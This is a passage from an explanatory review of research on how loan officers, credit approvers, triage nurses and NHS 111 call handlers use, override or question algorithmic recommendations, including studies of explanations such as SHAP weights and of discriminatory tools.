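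The officers often departed from the model's recommendations, and by a lot. They approved an average credit line of CNY 161,846, while the model recommended CNY 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2% and lent for about 25 months instead of 17. The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the study. The company told the researchers that officers seldom turn down an applicant whom the model has approved, so if the model wrongly approves someone, an officer is more likely to change the terms than to stop the loan.

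### Were the officers' terms more profitable?

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average loan earned CNY 13,153, and Chen and colleagues estimate that it would have earned CNY 12,109 on the model's terms. The officers therefore added CNY 1,044 per loan, or 8.6%. Profit here is the present value of what borrowers repaid minus what the company lent. It doesn't subtract the officer's pay, so the gain has to cover half an hour or more of an experienced person's time.

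Results varied widely from loan to loan. The average gain was only 0.2% of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points, and officers made about 43% of the loans less profitable. The worst decisions lost more than the best ones gained. The officer's terms cost the company 23.6% of the amount lent at the first percentile and added 11.4% at the 99th.

Nobody can observe what a loan would have earned on terms the borrower never received, so the comparison profit is an estimate that depends heavily on assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, the model recommended a credit line of ¥100,000 at 15.8%, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew ¥100,000, on which the company earned ¥5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that drawings shrink in proportion to the limit, so under the model's limit he would have drawn only ¥50,000 and the company would have earned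 ¥3,491. On that assumption, the officer added ¥2,442.

But the model's limit would have covered the whole ¥100,000. If the borrower had drawn the same amount at the model's higher rate, the company would have made about ¥6,982 by the same arithmetic, or about ¥1,049 more than under the officer's terms. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that, across their loans, drawings rose almost in step with credit limits. This is reasonable evidence, although officers may give the highest limits to the people who want to borrow the most.

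The assumption matters because the officers' gain came mainly from lending more. Their average credit line was 27% larger than the model's, but their average profit was only 8.6% higher, so they earned less on each yuan of credit they approved. A company with money to spare might accept that, but one with limited funds might do better with the model's credit lines.

Another assumption could make the officers look worse than they were. For applicants the model would have refused, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the model's suggested amount to somebody else at the previous month's average rate. If the company could not have found another borrower, refusing the applicant would have earned it no profit.

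The data don't include applications that the company refused, because Chinese privacy law does not let the company keep them. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparison, since the officer and the model agreed in nearly all of these cases. But without these applications, nobody can calculate a catch rate. Some of the applicants whom both refused would have repaid, and nobody knows how many of these wrong refusals by the model the officers left in place.

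The company also recovers the principal on nearly all its loans. It contacts late payers' relatives and business associates, sues if that fails, and operates in a country without personal bankruptcy. Generous overrides could cost far more at a lender less able to collect.

### What helped the officers and what hurt them

Chen and colleagues used the officers' written reasons to identify when the officers had relied on soft information. One officer wrote that the borrower's son strongly supported the family business and might help to repay the loan. Another wrote that debt had risen because of renovations to a family home, which were now complete. The researchers compared these loans with others, and made the same comparison for loans decided in circumstances that they expected to make officers' decisions worse.

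| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in the officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| An existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
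| Officer decides during the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Officer decides just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Officer asks for documents that the model has already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Customer officer works in a remote province | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than usual so far that day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
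| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

These effects are small compared with the variation between loans. All twelve circumstances, plus the month, the industry and the individual officer, explain only about 3% of that variation. The notes are imperfect evidence of what officers knew, because officers wrote them to justify their decisions. An officer who had already decided on a large credit line might write more to defend it, and larger lines raise the estimated profit.

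An explanation of a lawsuit or unusual cash flow was the only sign of soft information that held up, at least weakly, in every alternative calculation the researchers tried. In these cases the data contained something alarming, and the officer found out the reason for it.

The damage from targets also persisted despite every check. The number of approved loans was a key measure of officers' performance, and the company encouraged rivalry with a large screen in the meeting room that showed each officer's progress in real time. Officers who fell behind had a reason to approve loans quickly, and knowing more about credit would not have removed it. A separate problem is that loan officers rarely visit customer officers in remote provinces, so they have less chance to discover that one of them is misrepresenting borrowers.

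Chen and colleagues attribute two of the losses to distrust of the model. One officer told them that he and his colleagues, with more than ten years of experience, had better judgement than the model. But the researchers' measures of distrust are debatable. Borrowers with several loans are harder to assess, so officers might do worse with them even if they trusted the model completely. The other measure is asking for documents that the model has already processed, which a careful approver might have good reasons to do. When the researchers considered all the circumstances together, the estimated loss from these requests fell to 0.20 points and could have been due to chance, so it is poor evidence against looking at documents such as bank statements.

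On 1 July 2024 the company changed how it judged officers, giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. Afterwards, the benefit associated with notes about family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points, and the harm associated with a shared home province fell from 1.57 to 0.31. Fatigue, however, seemed to matter more. Decisions made in the busiest hours were no worse than others in the first half of the year, but 0.60 points worse in the second. At about the same time, the company also separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds borrowers, so the new bonus criteria may not explain all of these changes.

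### A trial of giving lenders more discretion

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomised trial of discretion with 428 lenders, all suppliers that let business customers pay later (trade credit). The lenders subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board. On 30 November 2018 the platform gave about half the lenders a slider that could raise or lower the recommended limit, and told them to use it to add their "expertise and private information".

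Lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendation, and many did. But before the trial, many firms needed the platform's credit report as paperwork for each loan, and some required staff to follow it strictly. The slider let lenders change the limit in the report itself. The trial therefore compares lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less. Lenders with the slider also received an email and the offer of a webinar on when to use it, and this reminder to think about private information may explain part of the effect.

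Lenders who had the slider departed further from the recommendations than the other lenders, but they did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that customers did not repay on time fell by 13% more than in the other group.

The improvement came only from privately held customers with no social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones that were on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Costello and colleagues suggest that models can now gather so much public information about such companies that human judgement adds little. Suppliers were more likely to have written notes about customers whose limits they had changed a lot, and these notes give an idea of what a model would miss. For example, one customer had assured its supplier that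 it would eventually pay because the supplier had offered generous terms from the beginning.

Discretion made late payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But orders grew much faster for suppliers with the slider, so some may have knowingly accepted slower payment to win business. If so, some overrides would count as errors under the model, which was built to predict payment, even though the suppliers were pleased with them because they also wanted sales.

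Two months is a short period for judging credit decisions. The researchers also did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, so the result about social media needs to be replicated.

### The knowledge behind useful overrides

People do not seem to add much by going over the same data as the model. A large American car lender randomly sent about two million loan applications either to an automated system or to human underwriters, which led to about 140,000 loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the automated loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters worked in place of the system and did not review its recommendations, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of a sign-off. But it suggests that an approver should hesitate to override a model when her reason is that she reads the same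 figures differently.

The humans matched the machine on simple, low-risk loans and fell behind on complex ones. Jansen and colleagues call a loan complex when it is hard to predict from the data whether the borrower will default. Their finding need not conflict with the German cases, in which staff helped because the customer was unusual. The severance case, for example, was not complex in that sense, because a person could settle it with one fact that the system lacked.

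Incentives explain part of the underwriters' poor results. The lender applied stricter rules to high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues report that underwriters were especially willing to fund high-risk borrowers just below that threshold, where they could offer a competitive rate and win the loan from rival lenders. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the threshold was eight percentage points lower when the machine had made the decision.

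*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) helps explain how a person who is worse with figures than a model can still be useful. Liu studied a small-business lender and separated the part of each decision based on recorded data from the part based on soft information. A model substantially outperformed the loan officers on the recorded data. The officers used only a few of the figures that mattered and concentrated on striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow, but they treated these as red flags and used them to decide where to ask questions. This fits the Chinese lender's results, where the most dependable sign of a useful override was an explanation for an alarming entry in the data.

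The best case for a second look at the same data comes from a study of LendingClub, an American online lending platform. After its algorithm set an interest rate, the platform randomly chose some borrowers for human verification. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared borrowers with identical credit profiles between 2007 and 2020 and found that those who went through verification ended up with higher rates. The increased rates predicted defaults better than the algorithm's rates alone. A higher rate can itself push a borrower into default, but the researchers used a 2016 shock to the platform's funding to isolate this effect, and concluded that the reviewers had mostly detected risk that was already there.

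Woo and colleagues think that the reviewers processed the same information differently from the algorithm. The reviewers may also have had new information. An article from Harvard's D3 describes LendingClub staff contacting employers to confirm that borrowers had the jobs they claimed, which the algorithm could not do. According to a 2010 case study cited in the article, half of the pre-approved borrowers whom the platform asked for verification did not complete it because they never replied. If the borrowers who replied differed from those who didn't, matching them on credit profiles would not fully remove the difference.

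Some overrides may follow patterns that a bank could build into its system. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines commercial loans for which a scorecard gives a preliminary risk rating and a manager then sets the final one. An algorithm predicted the manager's rating with more than 95% accuracy. High accuracy is easier to reach if managers often leave the preliminary rating unchanged. The algorithm's inputs also included assessments of how well each company was run, which presumably came from people. Still, if managers keep correcting the scorecard in the same way, the bank could correct it once and let them focus on facts the scorecard doesn't include.

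Approvers may also know about changes that have happened since the system was trained. Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, proposes that lenders keep human underwriters to protect against shocks that the training data did not include. For example, a branch adviser might hear that the town's largest employer is about to close, which would affect many of her customers at once.

None of these studies tested whether people who understood the model's calculations made better overrides. They also provide little evidence on how much credit training an approver needs, because the 24 Chinese officers were too alike in education and experience for the researchers to compare them. The training needed probably depends on what the approver has to judge. Judging whether a son will really pay his father's debts takes experience with borrowers, while working out whether a severance payment will last ten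 months takes only simple arithmetic.

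## Loan approval: whether explanations help the approver disagree at the right time

Some credit tools show an explanation with each recommendation, usually a list of the factors that influenced it most. Seeing these reasons might help approvers notice bad ones and override the system only when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this idea with real and simulated loans, and their results conflict.

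### What the approver sees

A typical explanation marks each fact about the applicant with plus or minus signs, using more signs for facts that count more. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that used this format. The participants worked in hiring or banking and chose between two applicants at a time. This example comes from the hiring half, and the bankers saw the same layout.

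| | Applicant A | Grade | Applicant B | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | + + | Female | − − |
| Age | 18–34 | + | 35–54 | = |
| Nationality | German | + | Italian | − |
| Education | Middle | = | Low | = |
| Income | High | + + | High | + + |
| Interview | Low | − | Low | − |
| Overall grade | | + | | − |

The applicants have the same grades for education, income and interview. A leads by seven signs, of which four come from gender, two from nationality and one from age. The rows for each attribute show that the tool rates him higher mostly because he is a German man. An approver who saw only the overall grades would conclude that A was the better candidate.

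Software can calculate such weights even for a model too complex to read directly. The tool in this experiment used LIME, which slightly changes an applicant's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another common method, SHAP, comes from game theory. It adds the facts about an applicant in every possible order and averages how far each one moves the prediction.

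Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default with no data about the applicant, 22% with only the two-year gap in her employment, 14% with only her income, and 30% with both. The gap adds 12 points if it comes first (22 − 10) and 16 if it comes second (30 − 14), so its weight is the average, 14. Income adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its weight is 6. The two weights add up to 20 points, the difference between the starting figure and the final prediction.

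These weights describe the model and contain no new facts about the borrower. If the model is wrong about employment gaps, the gap still gets a weight of 14. To find the mistake, the approver has to compare the explanation with something else. She might know that the applicant spent those two years studying, or notice that the reasons don't fit together, or recognise a factor that the bank must not use. The weights can also suggest what to ask the customer about, much as the loan officers in Liu's study used striking figures as red flags.

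### When the model's reasons contradict each other

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's help. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had about each applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Each evaluator first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision.

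The final decisions were better than both the evaluators' own and the algorithm's. Beating the algorithm is a demanding standard, because a lender could have used it alone. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's research page, showing the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of evaluators working with it when they had rich information about the applicant, and reduced that benefit when they had little.

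Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a relatively small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but more of their overrides corrected its mistakes. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted.

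Evaluators were helped to choose the right cases by what the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction. When the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent, evaluators were more likely to disagree and more likely to be right. For example, a tool might recommend refusing a loan while listing mostly factors in the applicant's favour. This is a promising warning sign for non-experts, because they can notice that the reasons clash without being able to predict who will default.

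An approver who sees a contradiction has good reason to look harder or escalate the case, but needs more evidence to override the recommendation with confidence. The recommendation may still be right, because models combine factors in ways that a list with one weight per factor can't show. In the SHAP example, the employment gap adds 12 or 16 points of risk, depending on whether the model also has the applicant's income, but the list shows only the single figure of 14.

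Disagreement for other reasons was much less useful. Evaluators disagreed more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but the extra disagreement did not improve the results, and too much of it made decisions worse.

The experiment varied what evaluators could see, so it provides little support for simply telling staff to be more sceptical. ASU News introduces the study as showing that loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations, but Lu attributes the improvement to "sensitivity to inconsistency" rather than scepticism about AI.

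### Explanations with a full file

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied the amount of information, whether a person worked with the machine, and whether the machine gave explanations. Evaluators with only extensive information or only explanations did not improve on the machine. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than when the machine decided alone, and the gap in outcomes between men and women shrank.

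Lu and Zhang think that combining an explanation with a full file made people reconsider the case, because a factor in the explanation drew their attention and they connected it with other facts they had overlooked. For instance, an explanation might flag a jump in an applicant's spending, and an evaluator with a full file might then notice that the applicant had opened a second shop that month. With a short file, the evaluator would have nothing to connect the jump to.

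A lender can also lower its default rate by refusing more people, including many who would have repaid. Lu and Zhang report that predictions became more accurate too, which makes this less of a concern. However, they worked on both experiments, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

People contributed most when the applicant's features formed no clear pattern, and Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine. The German bank does nearly the opposite by having analysts review its yellow-light cases. That may still make sense because the analysts have further criteria to use, but a middling score alone does not indicate that a person will do better.

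### Following a tool known to discriminate

Gaudeul and colleagues tested whether professionals would resist a tool after learning that it discriminated. They recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and the rest from hiring. Of the full sample, 44% had worked in their field for more than five years, and 55% often used decision-support software.

The lending was simulated. The researchers created borrowers by having 528 members of the public play a trust game. Each player received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units. Players could then return any amount, and returned 108 units on average. The bankers later chose one borrower from each of 12 pairs of players, and earned what one of their chosen borrowers had returned.

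About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third used a "fair" tool that considered age, education, income and an interview score. The rest used a "generic" tool that also considered gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a somewhat lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told participants which tool they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Everyone with a tool saw the plus and minus grades for each pair.

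Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory tool as the fair one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the overall grades were two steps apart, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most participants would have earned more by always following the tool.

Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair tool treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic tool favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally with either tool or none. The grades and the warning therefore did not stop the discrimination, even among people who often ignored the tool's advice.

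The experiment can't show what the explanations contributed, because no group used a tool without them. It also doesn't measure overreliance in the usual sense, because a recommendation based partly on gender can be unfair and still be right about who will return more money. The generic banking tool was more accurate than the fair one, at 91.7% against 84.5%, although the researchers did not check either on separate data. A banker who noticed the grade for gender and followed the tool anyway may have been doing what she was paid to do in the experiment.

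The trust game also leaves out much of what matters in lending. Someone's willingness to send money back to a stranger is a poor guide to whether they can afford a monthly repayment. The game is better evidence of how professionals respond to a discriminatory tool than of how well they judge credit.

Thirteen participants later took part in interviews and workshops. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that without feedback on outcomes, they could not judge whether their decisions or the tool's were good.

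### Choosing not to see the reasons

An approver may prefer not to know why the system made a recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. The AI had classed one of two borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and lend only to the low-risk borrower, or override it and lend to both. The trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), lists a planned sample of 2,500 online participants for the main experiment.

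About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others could earn a dollar depending on repayment. Tying the bonus to repayment made people more eager to see the ratings. However, Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that these participants were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation than those with a fixed bonus.

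This difference nearly vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. It also faded when he presented the explanation as purely financial, so laziness would not explain it. Participants with money at stake seem to have avoided learning that a profitable recommendation depended on race or gender, which Chan describes as willful ignorance.

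Participants had some reason to expect the explanation to matter. When they learned from it that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to lend to both borrowers. This was a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Chan also let participants cut the bonuses of others who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

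These were online participants with a dollar at stake, and professionals who make such decisions daily may behave differently. A loan officer has more to gain from avoiding an uncomfortable reason, but also more to lose if an auditor finds out. Still, the result complicates the case for paying approvers by how well their loans perform. The Chinese lender's officers seemed to use soft information better once defaults counted in their evaluation, but a similar incentive could make an approver less interested in whether the model treats people fairly.

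Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness and found a different reason people neglect explanations. The AI had labelled a loan high risk, and the applicant had a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the applicant had spent the gap earning a full-time professional certificate.

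That information makes the explanation more valuable. If the gap caused the label, the participant knows that the AI treated a harmless fact as a warning sign and can discount its warning. Otherwise, the warning stands. Yet participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

Approvers with soft information are often in this position. The German adviser knew that the man with the severance payment could manage for ten months without a pension. If his light had been red, she would still have needed to know whether the missing income was the reason, because he might also have had a history of missed payments, which the severance payment would not excuse. Chan's result suggests that an adviser may see less need for the system's reasons just when her own knowledge makes them useful.

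### Why the results differ

How much an explanation helps depends largely on what else the approver knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies of people who made decisions with AI. In one, people tried to detect deception, which they did badly without help, and all three types of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations made little difference because they offered little that people weren't already using. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss.

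The microloan experiments fit this account. An evaluator with a short file has little to check the listed reasons against, since they are drawn from the few facts she has just read. The professionals in the trust game had the same difficulty because the generic tool used exactly the six characteristics they could see.

When approvers know nothing that the model doesn't, they may do better with less detail. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to judge simplified versions of real applications. Some saw an AI's exact risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate and decided about 7% faster than those with the exact score. They were also 6 points more accurate than those without AI.

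The simpler signal worked because people misjudge how much weight to give a score. A specialist who distrusts the AI might refuse a loan with a score just above 50%, even though the score justifies approval. If she sees only "above the threshold", she treats that loan like the clearly good ones and approves it. Thresholds of 30% and 70% produced less accurate decisions. The specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's, so the result supports using a simple signal, such as a traffic light, for routine cases, but not for customers whose circumstances are missing from the data.

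Extra information also has to help the approver distinguish between borrowers. Lu's research page describes another experiment, in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, some written with a language model's help. When 15–30% of applicants had used a language model, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. When 60–75% had used one, the applications became so similar that evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions. A file full of polished statements may therefore give an approver little to compare with the lending model's reasons.

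The approver's incentives matter most when the explanation reveals something that conflicts with them. Noticing a contradiction helps an evaluator who wants to predict repayment, because it suggests that the prediction is wrong. But if the explanation reveals that a profitable recommendation depends on gender, acting on that information may cost her money. Both the bankers in the trust game and Chan's participants with a repayment bonus faced this conflict.

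Chan's participants nevertheless overrode the AI more often when they learned about the bias, while the professionals in the trust game did not become less likely to follow the discriminatory tool. This may be partly because Chan's participants could correct the unfairness by lending to both borrowers, whereas the professionals had to reject one applicant in every pair.

### Better decisions or more confidence

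Supporters of explanations can point to the microloan experiments, where people evaluating loan applications improved on an accurate algorithm. Having both reasons and a full file allowed them to correct some of its mistakes without second-guessing everything else. Chan's second experiment also makes clear how a reason can help. The approver can use it to see whether the fact she knows is the one the model got wrong.

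Critics worry that an explanation mainly makes a recommendation more convincing, whether or not the recommendation is right. Some of the best evidence for this comes from outside lending. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals with AI help. A bare recommendation to pass or reject brought their decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article from the technology company Okoone, reports that adding an explanation written by a language model removed that improvement. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators with an explanation rejected more proposals, including many that the experts wanted to advance.

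Showing reasons reduced wrong refusals in Wang and colleagues' loan experiment but increased wrong rejections in the innovation study. The tasks differed, and the innovation study measured errors against expert opinion rather than what later happened to the proposals. The form of the explanation may also matter. A list of factors can expose a contradiction, whereas a language model can usually write a coherent justification even for a mistaken refusal. If a bank replaced its plus and minus grades with fluent prose, it might remove the inconsistencies that helped evaluators find errors.

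Participants in the trust-game experiment followed the tool little more often than chance. But the screen they saw, with its visible grades and a warning about discrimination, could give a compliance department a different kind of false reassurance that the bank had dealt with the problem.

The case for showing reasons is therefore stronger for a risk analyst with a full file than for an adviser who must approve an online application from a customer she has never met. The adviser might still spot a forbidden factor or an obvious contradiction, but she would need someone to pass the case to, because she has little other information to help her settle it.

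## Emergency triage: how nurses and call handlers use a suggested urgency

A lending adviser who doubts a red light can usually hold the application for a day, but an emergency nurse or telephone call handler who doubts a suggested urgency has to decide while the patient waits. Triage nurses can treat the software as a second opinion, while many call handlers have no clinical training and could not safely set an urgency level without the software.

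### Triage levels

Triage means deciding how soon each patient needs care when staff cannot see everyone at once. Many emergency departments use five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. Hong Kong's public hospitals attach a target waiting time to each, as Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, explain:

| Level | Name | Target wait |
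|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical | None |
| 2 | Emergency | 10 minutes |
| 3 | Urgent | 30 minutes |
| 4 | Semi-urgent | 2 hours |
| 5 | Non-urgent | 3 hours |

Raising a level means making it more urgent, even though its number falls. Undertriage means giving a patient a level that is not urgent enough, which can delay treatment for a life-threatening illness. Overtriage means giving a patient a level that is too urgent, which takes staff and beds from people who need them more. Nurses make both mistakes even when they work without software. In Wong and Wong's sample from one hospital, the first nurse's level identified 117 (90%) of the 130 patients whose condition later proved serious.

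### From arrival to a confirmed level

Suppose a woman of 70 walks into an American emergency department with abdominal pain. The nurse records her age and sex, how she arrived, her main complaint, her current medical problems and five vital signs, including heart rate and blood pressure. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe a tool that uses these facts to estimate three probabilities:

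- that she will die in hospital or need intensive care
- that she will need emergency surgery
- that the hospital will admit her

The tool suggests level 1 or 2 if either of the first two probabilities passes a threshold. Otherwise, it suggests 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees the level and a plain-language explanation, which the software derives from SHAP weights like those in some loan tools. She can assign a different level.

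If the tool suggests level 4 and the nurse accepts, the woman probably goes to a fast-track area for minor cases. But the nurse may have noticed that the woman walks bent over and winces at each step, which the tool's inputs don't record. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, gives similar examples of information that models working from medical records lack, such as how a patient walks or answers questions.

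The nurse also needs to know what the tool predicts. Admission is only a rough stand-in for urgency, because a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and still go home the same day. She should also know how each level affects a patient's care. Levin and colleagues explain that in American departments, fast-track patients often get treatment quickly, while level 3 patients typically wait longer. Raising the woman from level 4 to level 3 may therefore get her a fuller examination but a longer wait.

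### Before and after at three American hospitals

Three emergency departments in the northeastern United States introduced this tool at different times between 2021 and 2023. Andrew Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before its introduction at each site with the 180 days after, about 175,000 visits in all, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The share of patients at each level changed considerably, according to the figures that Levin and colleagues give:

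| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

About 22,700 patients were at levels 1 and 2 in each period, but nurses became better at identifying those who would need critical care. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study, the sickest patients also reached critical care more than two hours sooner. Median visit length fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

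With no comparison hospitals, the study could not fully separate the tool's effect from seasonal or other changes at about the same time. It also did not establish whether better triage improved patients' health. This matters most for the extra patients at levels 4 and 5, because a faster visit helps a patient with a sprained ankle but endangers one with an undetected bleed. The hospitals had a financial reason to welcome the change, because their revenue rose by $15.4 million as they saw more patients. Some of the researchers who calculated that figure work for the tool's maker.

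Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses who often agreed with the tool with nurses who seldom did. The high-agreement nurses generally did better than the AI alone, and the low-agreement nurses always did worse than it. But nurses were not randomly assigned to agree or disagree, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement group may simply have had better clinical judgement. The comparison therefore doesn't show that nurses should agree with the tool more often.

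A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose every patient is either urgent or not, and the tool is right 80% of the time. One nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60%. Neither looks at the tool's suggestion, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The better nurse will match the tool in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the weaker nurse in 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). As in the study, the nurse who agrees with the tool more often is more accurate than the tool, and the nurse who agrees less often is less accurate, although the tool influenced neither of them. To measure its influence, researchers would need to show nurses the suggestion for a random selection of patients and hide it for the rest.

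### What other research on nurses adds

Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a year-long trial of CONCERN, a system that warns hospital ward staff when a patient is getting worse. Among more than 60,000 patients, the risk of death fell by more than 35% and the average stay shortened by more than half a day. CONCERN looks for patterns in what nurses record, so it uses soft information from their observations as well as vital signs. It gave warnings nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, but a triage nurse doesn't have two days. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether she should accept a suggested level 4 for a patient she has just met.

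A study at Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York compared nurses with a model at triage instead of testing them together. *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (Epocrates, 2025) reports that nurses correctly predicted whether the hospital would admit a patient 81.6% of the time, while the model was correct 85.4% of the time across 46,912 visits. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement. This is evidence against asking nurses to second-guess the model on admissions, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a patient who cannot wait.

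Nine emergency departments in Shanghai already give nurses AI-suggested urgency levels, but the study there, *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed their willingness to use the system. Hong, Crowder and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, reviewed 40 studies and concluded that the effects of such tools on nurses' work and patients' outcomes remain poorly defined. They found that clinicians consider technical charts a burden and prefer plain-language explanations that follow clinical guidelines.

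### Call handlers without clinical training

The clearest examples of non-experts in triage are call handlers. Most calls to NHS 111, England's phone line for urgent problems that do not seem life-threatening, go first to a health advisor with no clinical training. The advisor follows a program called NHS Pathways, which uses fixed rules written with clinical experts and does not learn from data. Health advisors also use it in more than half of England's 999 emergency services.

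The handler first asks about immediate dangers, such as unconsciousness. She then chooses the caller's main symptom, which opens a matching set of questions, or pathway. The questions run from the most serious possibilities to the least. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains that they stop when the program can't use the answers to rule out a problem that needs a certain kind of care. The result specifies a service and a time limit, such as a call from a clinician within two hours. HUC, one of the companies that run the service, says in *How does NHS 111 determine the right course of action* that the system "decides the outcome" from what the handler enters.

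A handler can follow this program without knowing why a certain rash is dangerous, but she has to choose the right pathway, ask the questions clearly and notice when an answer is unreliable. She usually has to do this without the patient's medical history, as England's health safety investigators (HSIB) noted in *NHS 111's response to callers with COVID-19-related symptoms during the pandemic* (2022). The wording of the questions also matters. After a death in March 2025, a coroner asked for better guidance on how handlers should question callers about breathing, and NHS England (2026) repeated this concern in its reply.

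Handlers must also get help from a clinician or transfer the call in certain situations, which NHS England (2026) set out in a July letter to another coroner. These include medicines or procedures that complicate the assessment, three "not sure" answers in one call, and any case in which the handler feels she has reached the limits of her knowledge. Handlers are taught the motto "If in doubt, shout", and a clinician must be available at all hours.

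Counting "not sure" answers is a good rule for non-experts because anyone can do it. The rule about the limits of the handler's knowledge is weaker, because a handler who has never heard of a complication may feel no doubt.

### How handlers work around the program

For *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (2013), Pope, Halford and colleagues spent nearly 500 hours between 2008 and 2010 watching staff use the program that NHS 111 later adopted. At a 999 centre, a handler sent an ambulance that the program had not recommended. The caller was elderly and anxious, had trouble hearing and speaking, and had already talked to two services. "Sometimes you let your heart rule your head", the handler said. At an out-of-hours doctors' service, handlers left the program early when it was heading for advice such as seeing a pharmacist within three days, and booked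 an appointment with a doctor instead.

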